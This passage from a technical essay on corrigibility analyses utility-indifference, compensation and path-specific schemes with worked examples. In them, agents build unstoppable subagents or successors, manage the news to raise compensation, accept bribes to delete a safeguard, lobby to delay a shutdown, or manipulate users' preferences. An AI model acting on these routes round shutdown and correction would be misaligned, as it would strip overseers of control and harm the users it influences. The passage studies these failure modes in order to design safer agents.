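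Arbital starts with a simplified version that conditions on the press in the ordinary way, and finds that there may be no such action. In the asteroid example, suppose the agent initially puts the chance of a press at 10%. It commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, which seems to reduce the chance of an impact to 10%. But the asteroid will almost certainly hit, so this commitment raises the chance of a press to 99%. It then looks better to commit to pressing only if the asteroid misses, because the impact falls into the cases without a press, which now have a weight of 1%. But this makes a press very unlikely, so the original commitment looks better again, and the agent keeps switching between the two.

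The same argument applies for any value of q, provided that an impact is equally bad under both utility functions. With a stable action, the agent uses the true probability of a press, so it has to count the impact at its true probability of 99%. But one of the two commitments always reduces the apparent chance of an impact to 50% or less, so the agent would always prefer that commitment to a stable action.

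### Cutting the link with the do-operator

The version Olah and Taylor proposed replaces ordinary conditioning with the *do-operator*, a tool the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. Conditioning on "no press" means looking only at the cases where nobody happens to press the button, while do(no press) means imagining that something from outside holds the button up whatever else happens, without changing the causes of a press.

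This removes the incentive in the coin example. If something holds the button up, the arm pushes against it in vain after tails, and the coin still lands heads half the time:

E[U_N | arm, do(no press)] = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Watching is also worth 5, so the agent won't give up anything to build the arm. The asteroid still has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, whatever the agent commits to.

Arbital mentions a suspected drawback: the agent may assign very low or zero probability to the world it is actually in. Cutting the links between the button and its causes stops the agent from wrongly expecting a press to prevent bad luck, but it also discards the information that a press usually happens for a reason.

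Take an invented case in which there is a 10% chance of a gas leak at a factory, and the staff press the button exactly when they discover one. An agent that cuts the links keeps the correct probability of a press, 10%, but treats the leak as unrelated to it:

| | True probability | Weight in the agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Leak and press | 10% | 1% |
| Press without a leak | 0% | 9% |
| Leak without a press | 0% | 9% |
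| Neither | 90% | 81% |

The agent gives 18% of its weight to situations that never occur, and only 1% to the emergency that its button is for. Suppose it must choose a shutdown procedure in advance. The fast procedure scores 1 point higher than the slow one if there is no leak and 5 points lower if there is. The agent calculates that the fast procedure is better by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average, so it prepares that one, even though every real shutdown will happen during a leak. If more facts were connected to the button, the agent could give far less weight to what actually happens.

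The events that change people's preferences can also change their circumstances. New parents may start reading about little except babies, and they have less time and different budgets. A recommender that treated readers' taste as unconnected to the rest of their lives would prepare for readers whose taste had narrowed but whose circumstances hadn't changed.

A path-specific objective may avoid both problems. It evaluates each action as if taste followed the reference course, so a campaign in bad months doesn't remove those months from the calculation. The plan is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (2 − 1) = 5.5, less than the 6 from leaving the reader alone. The reference course is also a forecast about the same world, so it can reflect that new parents have both narrow taste and little time. This is an inference from the formula, and it depends on how the designer estimates the reference course. If the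 designer assumes that current preferences stay fixed, or uses a simple rule for how taste usually changes, the link between taste and people's circumstances is lost again. The causal counterfactual described earlier is another solution, because its reward depends only on events that the agent can't bring about or prevent.

### Calculating the compensation at the moment of the press

MIRI treats the repeated failure of simple fixes as evidence of a deeper problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that difficulties in simple models probably reflect difficulties in real systems. One commenter on the post objects that *Corrigibility* considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another thinks that, even for such agents, the narrow problem of switching between two goals is already solved. This commenter independently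 found a method, then learned that it closely resembled Armstrong's indifference with a known change to prevent managing the news.

In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice is also walking around London, carrying a transmitter with a button. If anybody presses it, for whatever reason, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The transmitter then records his location, estimates how long each walk would take, and adjusts his reward so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

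Bob has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice from pressing it. He also can't use it to escape bad luck. If he has taken a wrong turn, the device bases the payment on where he is now, so the payment doesn't make up for the lost time. In the coin example, a press after tails would give the agent only what it could still expect at that point, which is nothing. Building the arm would therefore be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

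The compensation now depends on the bad news, whereas in the model of Soares and colleagues it depends only on the agent's first action, because the agent learns about the coin and the button at the same time. They note that a longer model would need a separate adjustment for every partial history. Armstrong's 2010 method calculates separate compensation after heads and after tails, but if an arm always presses after tails, the method divides by zero, as described earlier. The London device avoids this by estimating a walk that Bob could have taken, even if he never would have.

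The method seems sound for this narrow purpose, but the comment gives an example, not a proof, and the example depends on what information the device has. Suppose Bob hears that a closed road ahead will add 15 minutes to his walk to the bridge, and the device hasn't registered the closure. If he gets the button pressed immediately, he receives compensation for a 20-minute walk that would have taken 35, so he gains £15 by managing the news again. The commenter assumes that the calculation includes current traffic and forecasts, or that somebody works out the payment afterwards with full knowledge of what happened. That is reasonable for a walk, but it may not hold for a recommender, which could have information about its readers that nobody else has.

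If taste narrows over several weeks, the designer also has to pick a date for calculating the compensation. A recommender that can predict a bad month could then start its campaign early, so that the compensation is calculated before the bad figures arrive.

The example doesn't solve the problem of successors, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* finds the same weakness in indifference methods generally. The commenter says that Bob won't spend even one second on a route that passes close to both destinations, because the payment will cover any delay. For the same reason, if Bob could send a courier in his place, he would choose one who had no receiver and would walk to the bridge whatever Alice did, if that saved him a penny.

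Bob himself would leave Alice alone, but he has no reason to reject a courier who would take the transmitter from her. If that courier walked slightly faster than the others, Bob would prefer him.

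## Would it build successors, or use tools, that are not neutral?

Neutrality determines how an agent values outcomes, not what the things it builds will aim for. A neutral recommender neither gains nor loses when a reader's taste narrows. It therefore has no reason to build a successor for the sake of narrowing taste, but it may build one that does so if that one is easier to write or faster to run. Bob chose his courier for this kind of reason. The same can happen when the recommender sets up a subagent, uses a tool or asks a person for help.

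### Handing over to a subagent

Armstrong and O'Rourke define a test for agents with a corrective reward, which switch from a reward R to a reward R′. The test compares two plans that do equally well by R, one of which leaves the agent better placed to pursue R′ after the switch. They call the agent consistent if it values the better plan at least as highly as the other, and stable if it values the better plan more highly. As shown earlier, the agent expects V*(R) + ε × V(R′) before the switch, so the answer depends on ε:

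- If ε is above zero, the better plan has the higher total, and the agent is stable.
- If ε is zero, the totals are equal, and the agent is only consistent.
- If ε is below zero, the agent prefers the worse plan and is neither.

If ε is zero, the agent could delete itself and hand control to a subagent that permanently maximises R, and it would expect the same total. Even the stable version passes only a mild test, because the two plans have to tie under R.

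*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* reports a simulation of the same problem. An agent makes petrol cars and should switch to electric ones when somebody presses a button. It can build a second petrol line run by a subagent, which either obeys a stop signal or can't process one. Both kinds of line cost the same. An agent without compensation builds the stoppable line, because it expects a penalty for making petrol cars after the button is pressed. An agent with full compensation is indifferent between the two. An agent with 90% of the compensation also builds the stoppable line, but it gains a weak incentive to influence whether somebody presses the button, which is the same trade-off that ε creates.

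Building a subagent is one of several ways to make a commitment that outlasts a change of goal. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post, says that an agent that follows one utility function until its shutdown button is pressed might create child agents that maximise this function and resist shutdown, or commit itself in advance by other means. The contract with a marketing firm in the previous section was such a commitment, and it required no new agent.

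### A second layer of compensation, and an agent in stasis

An agent can also replace parts of itself. Armstrong's proposal of *double indifference* deals with one such part, the module that estimates expected values. As described earlier, an agent can raise its compensation by distorting this module. But it can't distort the module very much, because it has to make its own decisions with the distorted estimates.

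A payment that cancelled every effect of changing the module would go too far, since a new module may simply be more accurate. Armstrong's second layer cancels only the part of the change that comes from the compensation. When the agent changes modules, it gives up the compensation that the new module would calculate and gets what the old one would have calculated instead. No second layer is necessary if, for any quantity X,

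E_old[E_new[X]] = E_old[X].

This means the old module doesn't expect the new one's estimates to be higher or lower on average. Armstrong notes that this resembles the condition he placed on agents that learn their values from people.

*Example of double indifference* finds a gap in the first version of the formula. An agent whose module is good, though biased, can switch to a worse one while it has no decisions to make, knowing that it will switch back before any decision matters. The agent loses nothing by doing this and gains the compensation for switching back. To close the gap, the formula has to subtract later compensations of the same kind from each compensation.

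All this keeps the agent from tampering with its own forecasts, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to care what a successor does once the goal has changed. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal gave the example of an agent that makes paperclips but will switch to staples if a button is down. The agent builds a subagent and then goes into stasis, so it doesn't see what happens afterwards. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely, and each unit makes one paperclip. The subagent can also press the button, and it can make 42 staples whatever its resources.

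If the subagent never presses the button, the agent expects 5.5 paperclips. Suppose instead that the subagent presses it whenever it gets 5 units or fewer. The cases without a press then average 8 paperclips, and if the agent uses this 8 to calculate its compensation after a press, it expects

½ × 8 + ½ × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8.

So the agent would seem to manage the news through its subagent. Stasis matters because compensation calculated when the button is pressed, as in the London example, accounts for the bad luck the agent has already seen, and an agent in stasis hasn't seen any.

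Armstrong replied that this calculation uses the wrong cases. In his design, pressing the button only starts the switch, which has a small chance of failing. The compensation comes from the cases in which the subagent pressed the button and the switch failed. In those cases the subagent has 1 to 5 units and makes 3 paperclips on average, so the agent expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, the same as without the trick. The commenter agreed and concluded that an agent that only builds a subagent and then sleeps behaves like a paperclip maximiser that assumes the switch will fail.

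This removes the incentive to manage the news, but the 42 staples still cancel out of the calculation. A subagent that made no staples at all after a switch would also be worth 5.5, so the agent would build that one instead if it took slightly fewer resources to build.

Armstrong's reply helps the recommender only if campaigns fail at random. In the earlier case, a reader with varied taste is worth 10 in a good month and 2 in a bad one, and the recommender considers writing a successor that campaigns in bad months and then switching itself off. If campaigns fail at random, a reader is worth 2 − 1 = 1 when one fails. The successor's rule is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, less than the 6 from leaving readers alone. But if campaigns fail only with a few devoted readers, who are worth 8 even in a bad month, the rule is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (8 − 1) = 8.5, and the recommender writes the successor.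 Readers who resist a campaign probably have a reason to, unlike a chance device on a button's wire, which fails at random.

### A switch that is almost never broken

*A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*, another forum post, tries to get indifference without compensation. Its off-switch works in the following way:

1. A program draws a random number x between 0 and 10¹⁰⁰. The switch is broken only if x is 0.
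2. The program scrambles x into another number, y, which takes heavy computation to unscramble, and erases x.
3. The program writes y into the agent's utility function. If x is 0, the agent receives its normal utility u. Otherwise it receives at most a tiny amount α, and the less it does, the more of α it gets.

Finding out x would use up resources, and outside the one case in which the switch is broken the agent can gain no more than α. So it doesn't try to find out, and acts as if x were 0. On that assumption pressing the switch does nothing, and the agent has no reason to prevent it. (A commenter noticed that the agent needn't unscramble y. It can scramble 0 and see whether the result is y, so scrambling has to be expensive too.)

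Armstrong objected in the comments that the agent could build a subagent that maximises u and then terminate itself. If x is 0, the subagent produces the normal utility. If it isn't, the agent gets α for stopping early. Either way the agent does well by its own objective, and a u-maximiser that the switch doesn't control keeps working. Armstrong concluded that the design, "like most indifference designs, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable". The post's author then changed the formula so that an agent that terminates itself gets no normal utility. This removes the agent's reward for terminating itself, but Armstrong replied that the design still isn't stable, because the agent may still build u-maximising subagents and isn't directly worse off for doing so.

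The author has since added a note that the post no longer deserves attention, so the design matters little. Armstrong's verdict on "most indifference designs" has better support elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove it for the corrective reward when ε is zero, and Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues implies it for their version of compensation.

The author also suggested in the discussion that an agent with a corrective reward might build a saboteur, a subagent that works against R′ after the switch, to raise its compensation, but withdrew the idea as probably incorrect. The author was right to withdraw it, because the compensation only makes up for what the saboteur destroys, so the agent gains nothing. But the agent also loses nothing, so it would accept a saboteur that came with some useful tool.

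### Several neutral agents at once

Agents that are indifferent to being interrupted may still have reasons to interrupt one another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines learning programs that end up with equally good policies whether or not people interrupt them during training. When several such programs learn together, each also learns how the others behave, so interruptions again affect what it learns. The paper uses self-driving cars as its example and concludes that giving each car a safe learning method designed for a single agent isn't enough.

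In a forum adaptation of the example, two cars train for a race on a practice track that sometimes ices over. The real track won't have ice, so the controllers don't want the cars to learn to avoid it. When a car skids, they brake it remotely and compensate it. As a result, neither car learns to avoid being forced onto the ice, but each learns to force the other onto it because that slows the other car down.

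When any car is interrupted, the proposed remedy adjusts every car's reward to offset the change in what it expected to earn. Suppose the second car has a 40% chance of winning, which rises to 100% if it forces the first car onto the ice. The first car's expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0, so it receives 0.6. The second car's rises from 0.4 to 1, so it loses 0.6. Neither car then has a reason to cause or prevent an interruption.

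To set these payments, the designer has to know each car's reward function and what each car would do under every combination of rewards. A critic in the comments pointed out that an agent that joins later could break the arrangement. A subagent is one such agent, and the agent that builds it decides when it joins and what it aims for.

Influence on people can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a video service and a music service compete for a user's evenings, and each receives compensation only for changes in the user's taste for its own product. If the user tires of videos, compensation covers the video service's loss, so it has no reason to prevent the change. The music service gains the free evenings with no compensation to cancel the gain, so it has a reason to put the user off videos. To be neutral about influencing the user, each service needs compensation for changes in every taste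 that affects its reward, including tastes for things it doesn't supply.

### Comparing two successors

How much will the recommender give up for a neutral successor? The calculations below use the definitions already given, but they aren't published results. The recommender can write a neutral successor or an influencing one, which runs the campaign and then shows each reader whatever that reader's actual taste favours. The campaign succeeds 90% of the time and lowers the reward by c, which was 1 in the earlier examples. Neutrality isn't free, because somebody has to estimate the reference course or the compensation, so assume that building it in costs 0.1. (In the recommendation simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, every version of the path-specific objective added less than 15% to the training time.)

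**Compensation.** The neutral successor is worth 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. The influencing one is worth

0.9 × (10 − c − 4) + 0.1 × (6 − c) = 6 − c.

The recommender therefore builds the influencing successor whenever the campaign reduces the total by less than 0.1. This is because Armstrong's definition compares worlds that share the same history up to the moment when taste narrows or doesn't. That history includes the choice of successor and the campaign, so the reduction, c, stays in the total. The gain of 4 and the success rate both drop out, so a far more persuasive successor would be worth the same. The corrective reward of Armstrong and O'Rourke also gives 6 − c, as long as the old reward uses a stored record of the reader's taste.

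A cost below 0.1 is plausible, because a recommender has to show readers something anyway. If its ordinary choice of articles can serve as the campaign, the campaign may add almost no cost.

**Actual events, scored by the reference taste.** Now suppose the recommender's reward takes the articles that readers really see and scores them by the taste they would have had on the reference course, which is varied. Narrow content earns 3 by that standard. If the campaign succeeds, the influencing successor shows narrow content, so it is worth

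0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 − c = 3.3 − c.

A successor that would run the campaign scores below the neutral successor's 5.9, even if the campaign uses no resources (c = 0). The recommender would give up as much as 2.7 + c to have the neutral successor instead.

The policy counterfactual is defined so that a hypothetical event determines which reward function applies, and that function then scores the actual history. But the function for varied taste has to score the articles themselves. If it counted clicks, a reader with narrow taste would click on the narrow content, and the influencing successor would be worth 9.6 − c.

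The protection is also indirect, because the recommender loses when its successor *serves* the new taste, not when it changes the old one. Suppose a successor shifts readers to a different mix of topics that is equally good by their reference taste. Its articles still earn 6, so the successor is worth 6 − c, and the threshold of 0.1 applies again. The recommender would equally reject a successor that served a taste that had changed for an unrelated reason, such as a new job.

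Under a **path-specific objective**, the recommender evaluates its successor as if the reader's taste followed the reference course. The formula that Farquhar and colleagues derive uses the reference taste in every later calculation that depends on taste, so the recommender assumes its successor will see that taste too. In the recommender's model, the influencing successor runs its campaign, still finds a reader with varied taste, and shows varied articles. This successor is worth 6 − c, so the recommender again builds it if c is below 0.1.

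| Maker's objective | Neutral successor | Influencing successor | Builds the influencing one if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary click-maximiser | 5.9 | 9.6 − c | c is below 3.7 |
| Compensation | 5.9 | 6 − c | c is below 0.1 |
| Actual events, reference taste | 5.9 | 3.3 − c | never |
| Path-specific objective | 5.9 | 6 − c | c is below 0.1 |

The causal counterfactual has the same threshold as compensation. It counts only shielded readers, whom the campaign can't reach, so the two successors are worth 0.059 and 0.06 − c/100.

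The path-specific model can also deter the recommender by accident from building a successor that influences the reader. For example, a successor might repeat a campaign every week until the reader's taste narrows, where each week of campaigning lowers the successor's value by 0.02. In reality the campaign would usually succeed in the first week, but in the recommender's model the taste never narrows. The modeled successor therefore campaigns for all ten weeks of its run, which lowers its value by 0.2 to 5.8, and the recommender rejects it. The recommender does accept a successor that runs the campaign only once, which it values at 5.98.

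A designer could try to get the better result by having the model predict the successor's behaviour from the reader's actual taste while still scoring the articles by the reference taste. The influencing successor would then be worth 3.3 − c. But, as with Monday's and Tuesday's articles, a recommender whose successor served readers' actual taste would gain by keeping that taste varied. In this example, the objective leads the recommender to reject an influencing successor by making the recommender's score depend on the reader's actual taste.

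### Tools, persuaders and bought services

The recommender could pay for an influencing program instead of writing one. Suppose a company sells a tool that maximises *engagement*, meaning clicks and time on the site, for a fee of 1 per reader. The tool narrows taste 90% of the time. Whether the recommender has a reason to use it depends on how the recommender's model represents the tool.

If the model has a path from the tool through the reader's taste to clicks, the path-specific objective doesn't count the clicks gained along it. The objective also cuts the arrows into taste from the rest of the world, so it doesn't matter that something other than the recommender does the influencing. The tool is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and the recommender doesn't hire it.

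But the recommender may know only the tool's sales record, which shows that sites using it earn an average of 9.6 per reader. Its model then has an arrow straight from the tool to clicks, with no taste in between. The objective has no path through taste to cut, so the recommender values the tool at 9.6 − 1 = 8.6, the same as the ordinary recommender expected from its own campaign, and hires it. The objective is the same in both cases, and the only difference is the missing taste variable. Farquhar and colleagues say that drawing the diagram is one of the difficulties of their method, because it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. Bought services make this harder, since a seller may not reveal, or even know, how its product works.

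Compensation does better here because it responds to an event rather than a path. A compensated recommender can ignore how the tool works, as long as it can tell whether a reader's taste has narrowed and how much the reader would have been worth if it hadn't. The tool is then worth 5. But if the tool changes something the event doesn't cover, such as how lonely readers feel without the site, compensation doesn't cancel the gain.

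Neither compensation nor a path-specific objective helps when the recommender uses the tool for some other job. Suppose the tool writes headlines for 0.5 less than a neutral one, but narrows readers' taste while doing so. Under either method, the recommender values it at 0.5 more than the neutral tool and chooses it. Scoring actual events by the reference taste doesn't prevent this either. The recommender still chooses the articles, and it keeps showing varied ones to readers who no longer want them.

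This undermines an assumption behind removing incentives. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a case to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling, and suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way. A neutral agent is like the clumsy handler, because it isn't trying to influence people. But an engagement-maximising tool looks for the right places to press, so readers face a deliberate attempt to influence them, even though the influence is only a side effect for the recommender that uses the tool.

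*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a similar gap for subagents that do only part of a job. Its improved agents avoid building unstoppable subagents that make whole petrol cars, because cars made after the stop button is pressed bring a penalty. But they don't avoid building unstoppable subagents that make only petrol engines, because the penalty counts finished cars. The paper predicts that agents will keep control of their subagents anyway, since an agent that is unsure of its future goals will want to be able to redirect them. It relies on this prediction to meet the requirement about subagents. That may be reasonable for a stop button, but it does little to ensure neutrality, because a recommender can keep full control of a tool that influences people.

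Hiring would also be hard to cover with a list of forbidden actions. The extension of *Corrigibility Transformation* to new agents assumes a known set of actions that create agents without the desired property, and penalizes those actions by more than the agent could gain from them. The paper suggests that, for now, the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on the wrong kind of goal. An agent that hires an existing tool trains nothing, so a list like this would not cover hiring.

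The recommender might also influence readers through other people, for example by suggesting that a popular columnist write a series on a single topic. If the model includes her effect on readers' taste, the path-specific objective excludes any gain from that effect, as it does with the tool, but still counts the new visitors she attracts. But if the designer protects only readers' preferences, the recommender is still free to influence the columnist's preferences, or those of the editor who decides how much space it gets.

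A participant in the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem* describes an AI that makes money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend makes the owner richer and also less likely to switch the AI off. The participant didn't know whether this influence was ordinary work or a bribe. Someone else replied that, with good enough methods for looking inside the AI, one could check whether it had counted the lower chance of a shutdown in favour of the plan.

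A path-specific objective is built to value the stipend as if the owner's wish to keep the AI running stayed on its reference course, so the AI seeks the stipend only if the money alone justifies the effort. But to get the stipend, the AI also had to change officials' minds. If the designer protected only the owner's preferences, the objective treats persuading the government as a way of making money and rewards it in full.

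Influence through people is also hard to undo. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a hypothetical agent that starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. After the button is pressed, the agent will probably stop the subsidy. It is unclear whether the agent may disband the club, or must stop the members from founding another with their own money. If a recommender subsidised a fan club for one topic, replacing the recommender with a perfectly neutral successor would not end the club's influence on its members.

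The paper suggests making tools with a stop function cheaper for agents to buy than tools without one. The same approach could work for neutrality, since a neutral agent won't give up anything to get an influencing tool instead of a neutral one, or the reverse. In the comparison above, an influencing successor with a free campaign wins by only 0.1, so a charge of 0.11 on such programs would reverse the choice. The charge works only if somebody can tell which programs influence people, and an agent whose model assigns a tool the full 9.6 would pay it anyway.

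## Can the agent be given a reason to stay neutral, and at what cost?

A penalty on programs that influence people works from outside the agent. A designer could instead change the agent's objective so that the agent does worse by it when its successor isn't neutral. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this for shutdown and goal changes. The main difficulty is that an agent with a reason to stay neutral may also have a reason to stop people from changing it.

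### Compensation that doesn't make up for a bad successor

The agent in Soares and colleagues' model leaves out its shutdown code because its compensation rises by as much value as the omission destroys. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* attributes part of this result to the model's placement of the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. The paper instead puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent's actions can change it. Its agent is the realistic kind in Everitt and colleagues' comparison, meaning that it judges rewrites by its present function.

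Let R_N be the normal reward and R_S the reward for shutting down properly. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S).

V(R_N) is the R_N reward that an R_N maximiser could still earn from that moment on, and V(R_S) is the R_S reward that an R_S maximiser could still earn. Soares and colleagues subtract what the agent's real successor will achieve after a press, whereas this formula subtracts what a proper R_S maximiser would achieve in the successor's place.

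In the earlier example, leaving out the shutdown code gains 0.01 under normal operation and loses 1,000 after a press. An agent that keeps the code expects 100 with or without a press. If it leaves the code out, a proper R_S maximiser could still have achieved 0, so the compensation is only 100.01, and the total after a press is −1,000 + 100.01 = −899.99. The agent therefore keeps the code as reliably as it would with a fixed adjustment, but this adjustment also adapts if the agent wins the lottery.

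*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* proves the general version. If there is any chance of a press, the agent does better by keeping R_S than by replacing it with a function that would change its behaviour after the press. A simulation of the car factory shows which rewrites the agent rejects. After a press, the reward is −2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. The agent is indifferent to a rewrite that raises the petrol reward to 0.5, because its successor would still build electric cars, but it rejects one that raises it to 1 or more.

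This protects the successor's goals but not its abilities. In another run, something is going to disable the electric production line, and the agent could prevent this early on by giving up one car. It doesn't, because losing the line would lower V(R_S) too, and the two effects cancel. The proposed remedy is a penalty of 10,000 whenever an R_S maximiser's prospects fall below a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent saves the line, but the designer has to choose the minimum.

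In the recommender example, the button press corresponds to a reader's taste narrowing. Under this formula, unlike Soares and colleagues' version, the recommender has a reason to write a successor that aims to serve readers well when their taste has narrowed. Whether the successor will influence readers' taste in the first place is a separate question.

### What the agent will sell its safeguard for

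The simulated agent can also lobby. People in the factory's world are deciding whether to stop petrol cars, and the agent can delay their decision by giving up one car per step. An agent without compensation lobbies whenever it has any power to do so. With the new formula, the agent didn't lobby in any of the five runs shown, which covered a wide range of lobbying power. Lobbying is the closest these simulations come to influence on what people want.

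A character called the Bribal Cat then offers the agent petrol cars for deleting the compensation. The agent turns down an offer of four cars but accepts an offer of six, and its successor then lobbies.

The agent loses only about as many cars as its successor fails to build while lobbying, because a later press is neither better nor worse by the agent's original objective. The compensated recommender judged its successors the same way. The new formula gives the agent a reason to care what its successor does after the press, but no reason to care whether the successor stays neutral about the press itself.

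A direct penalty increases the number of cars it takes to get the agent to accept a change to its reward function. If the penalty for any change is 10,000, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But an agent facing such a large penalty might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. It also becomes easy to blackmail. Somebody who threatens to modify the function unless the agent hands over two cars will get them, even if the threat isn't very credible.

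No objective can prevent some losses, such as an animal getting into the hardware and chewing the wiring. The proofs therefore assume that the agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact. They also assume that the world doesn't react to which function the agent has, and the paper shows what can happen without this second assumption. The agent can build a device that detects a pure R_S maximiser and sabotages its electric cars. The real agent never sets the device off, because its code contains the combined function. But the formula uses the value that a pure R_S maximiser would get, so V(R_S) falls and the compensation rises. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the compensation sooner. A revised formula instead uses the value the agent would get by pursuing R_S while its code still contains the combined function, so the device isn't triggered.

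Even a protected agent wastes effort because of its indifference. In one run, it stops production to improve the petrol line just before the press and never uses the improvement. A recommender built this way would keep commissioning varied articles for readers whose taste was obviously about to narrow.

### A veto that the agent has no reason to use

*Corrigibility Transformation* starts from any goal and builds a version that accepts *updates*, meaning changes of goal that arrive through an approved channel. The method has three steps:

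1. The new goal looks only one step ahead. It rewards each action by the total that the original goal would expect to follow from it.
2. The agent can reject any update at no cost, and the reward for each action is calculated as if it will.
3. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch subtracts 1, and the bonus is 0.1. Doing the task while accepting updates is worth only 4 under the original goal, because an update would probably interrupt the task.

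| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 4 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch first, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

When the agent can reject an update without penalty, unplugging the switch only wastes effort, and the bonus makes the agent accept the update anyway. The paper proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid updates and that the agent performs as well as the original until an update arrives. The value estimates don't have to be accurate, because the agent uses the same estimate whether it accepts or rejects. The agent can also receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by distorting its own beliefs.

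The proof requires that the rest of the world not react to which goal the agent has, and that the original goal not value preventing updates for its own sake. Interfering with the approved channel must also have some downside for the agent, because the method doesn't discourage interference that has none.

A transformed agent might still create an agent that resists updates, either because such an agent is cheaper to train or because nobody can change its goal halfway through a job. *Corrigibility Transformation* deals with the second reason by extending the veto, so that each agent can reject updates to itself, to every agent it creates, and to every agent those create in turn. Making a descendant open to correction then does not set back the original goal. For the first reason, the paper relies on the list of penalised actions described earlier, which an agent could escape by hiring an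 existing tool. The paper adds that the list has to be more complete when the forbidden agents are more useful, because the agent will go to greater lengths to get round it on a technicality.

The veto also creates a weakness, because updating a late descendant requires the consent of every predecessor in its line. The transformation gives each predecessor a reason to consent, but any predecessor that lost its transformed goal could block every correction to its descendants.

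The experiments used small grid worlds. In the first, the agent's path crossed tiles that might shut it down. Some tiles had the authority to do so and some didn't, and the agent could disable either kind. The transformed agent usually disabled only the unauthorised ones, while agents trained in other ways almost never did this. In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. The transformed agent behaved most like an agent trained without updates. An agent given a large reward for being updated came close, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it to go and get updated. Neither experiment let the agent create other agents.

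Whether the method makes a recommender neutral depends on what counts as an update. Suppose the recommender scores articles against a stored record of the reader's taste, and an update replaces that record. If it evaluates the campaign as if it will keep the old record, it leaves the reader alone, as it did under compensation with a stored record. But if the recommender counts clicks, a change in the reader's taste doesn't change its goal. The campaign is still worth 8.6, and the transformation preserves it because it is designed to keep the behavior the original goal would produce. Engineers could correct the recommender without resistance, but only after they had noticed the campaign.

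### Putting safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five goals instead of balancing two. The agent should first defer to people, then keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact on the world, and finally do its task. The objective is a weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher-ranked goal.

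For example, if the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. Any impact that counts then incurs a weighted penalty of at least 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while the task reward can vary by only 2.

For a single decision, the paper proves that the best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimise impact. It also gives a guarantee for many decisions in a row, but its assumptions are severe. Write γ for the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed the combined size of all the terms multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ). The margin for low impact can't exceed that term's own weight, and the combined size is more than four times that weight. This gives

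8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9.

So the theorem, as stated, covers only agents that hardly look past the present step. The bound on failures also multiplies any error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. With γ = 0.1, that is 111 after three rounds and more than a billion after ten. The single-decision result is much stronger, but it doesn't cover successors.

The paper requires every agent the assistant creates to meet the same standard at all later times. This requirement is met by definition, because the action that creates a new agent copies all five goals into it. An assistant that can make only faithful copies never has to choose between a neutral successor and one that takes fewer resources, so the proof doesn't show which it would prefer.

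The low-impact goal does contain something closer to a preference. It can include a penalty for changes to the agent's own goals, based on how much an action changes the chance that those goals stay the same, compared with doing nothing. Raising that chance is penalized as well as lowering it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers will rewrite the goals tonight. An action that stops them raises the chance that the goals stay the same from 50% to 100%, and is penalized as much as an action that lowers it to 0%. The agent therefore has a reason not to change its own goals and an equal reason not to interfere when other people change them.

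This is an attractive way to give an agent a reason to preserve its values without making it resist correction. However, the comparison restarts at each step, and an agent can evade impact penalties that work this way by creating a subagent, as described earlier. The protection again depends on every new agent being a faithful copy.

The ranking is too strict to apply to readers. If changes in taste counted as impact, a recommender would have to put avoiding them ahead of its task. Almost anything it shows will change somebody's taste, so it would pick whatever changed taste least, which might mean showing nothing.

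### Would such an agent hide what it builds?

*Corrigibility Transformation* criticises a recent proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to train agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). Such an agent prefers one course of events to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. If the shutdown times differ, it picks at random, and improving either course doesn't change this. Thornley argues that an otherwise competent agent of this kind won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely.

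The idea carries over to influence if the recommender compares only outcomes in which the reader ends up with the same taste:

| | Campaign | Leave the reader alone |
|---|---|---|
| Taste stays varied | 5 | 6 |
| Taste narrows | 9 | 10 |

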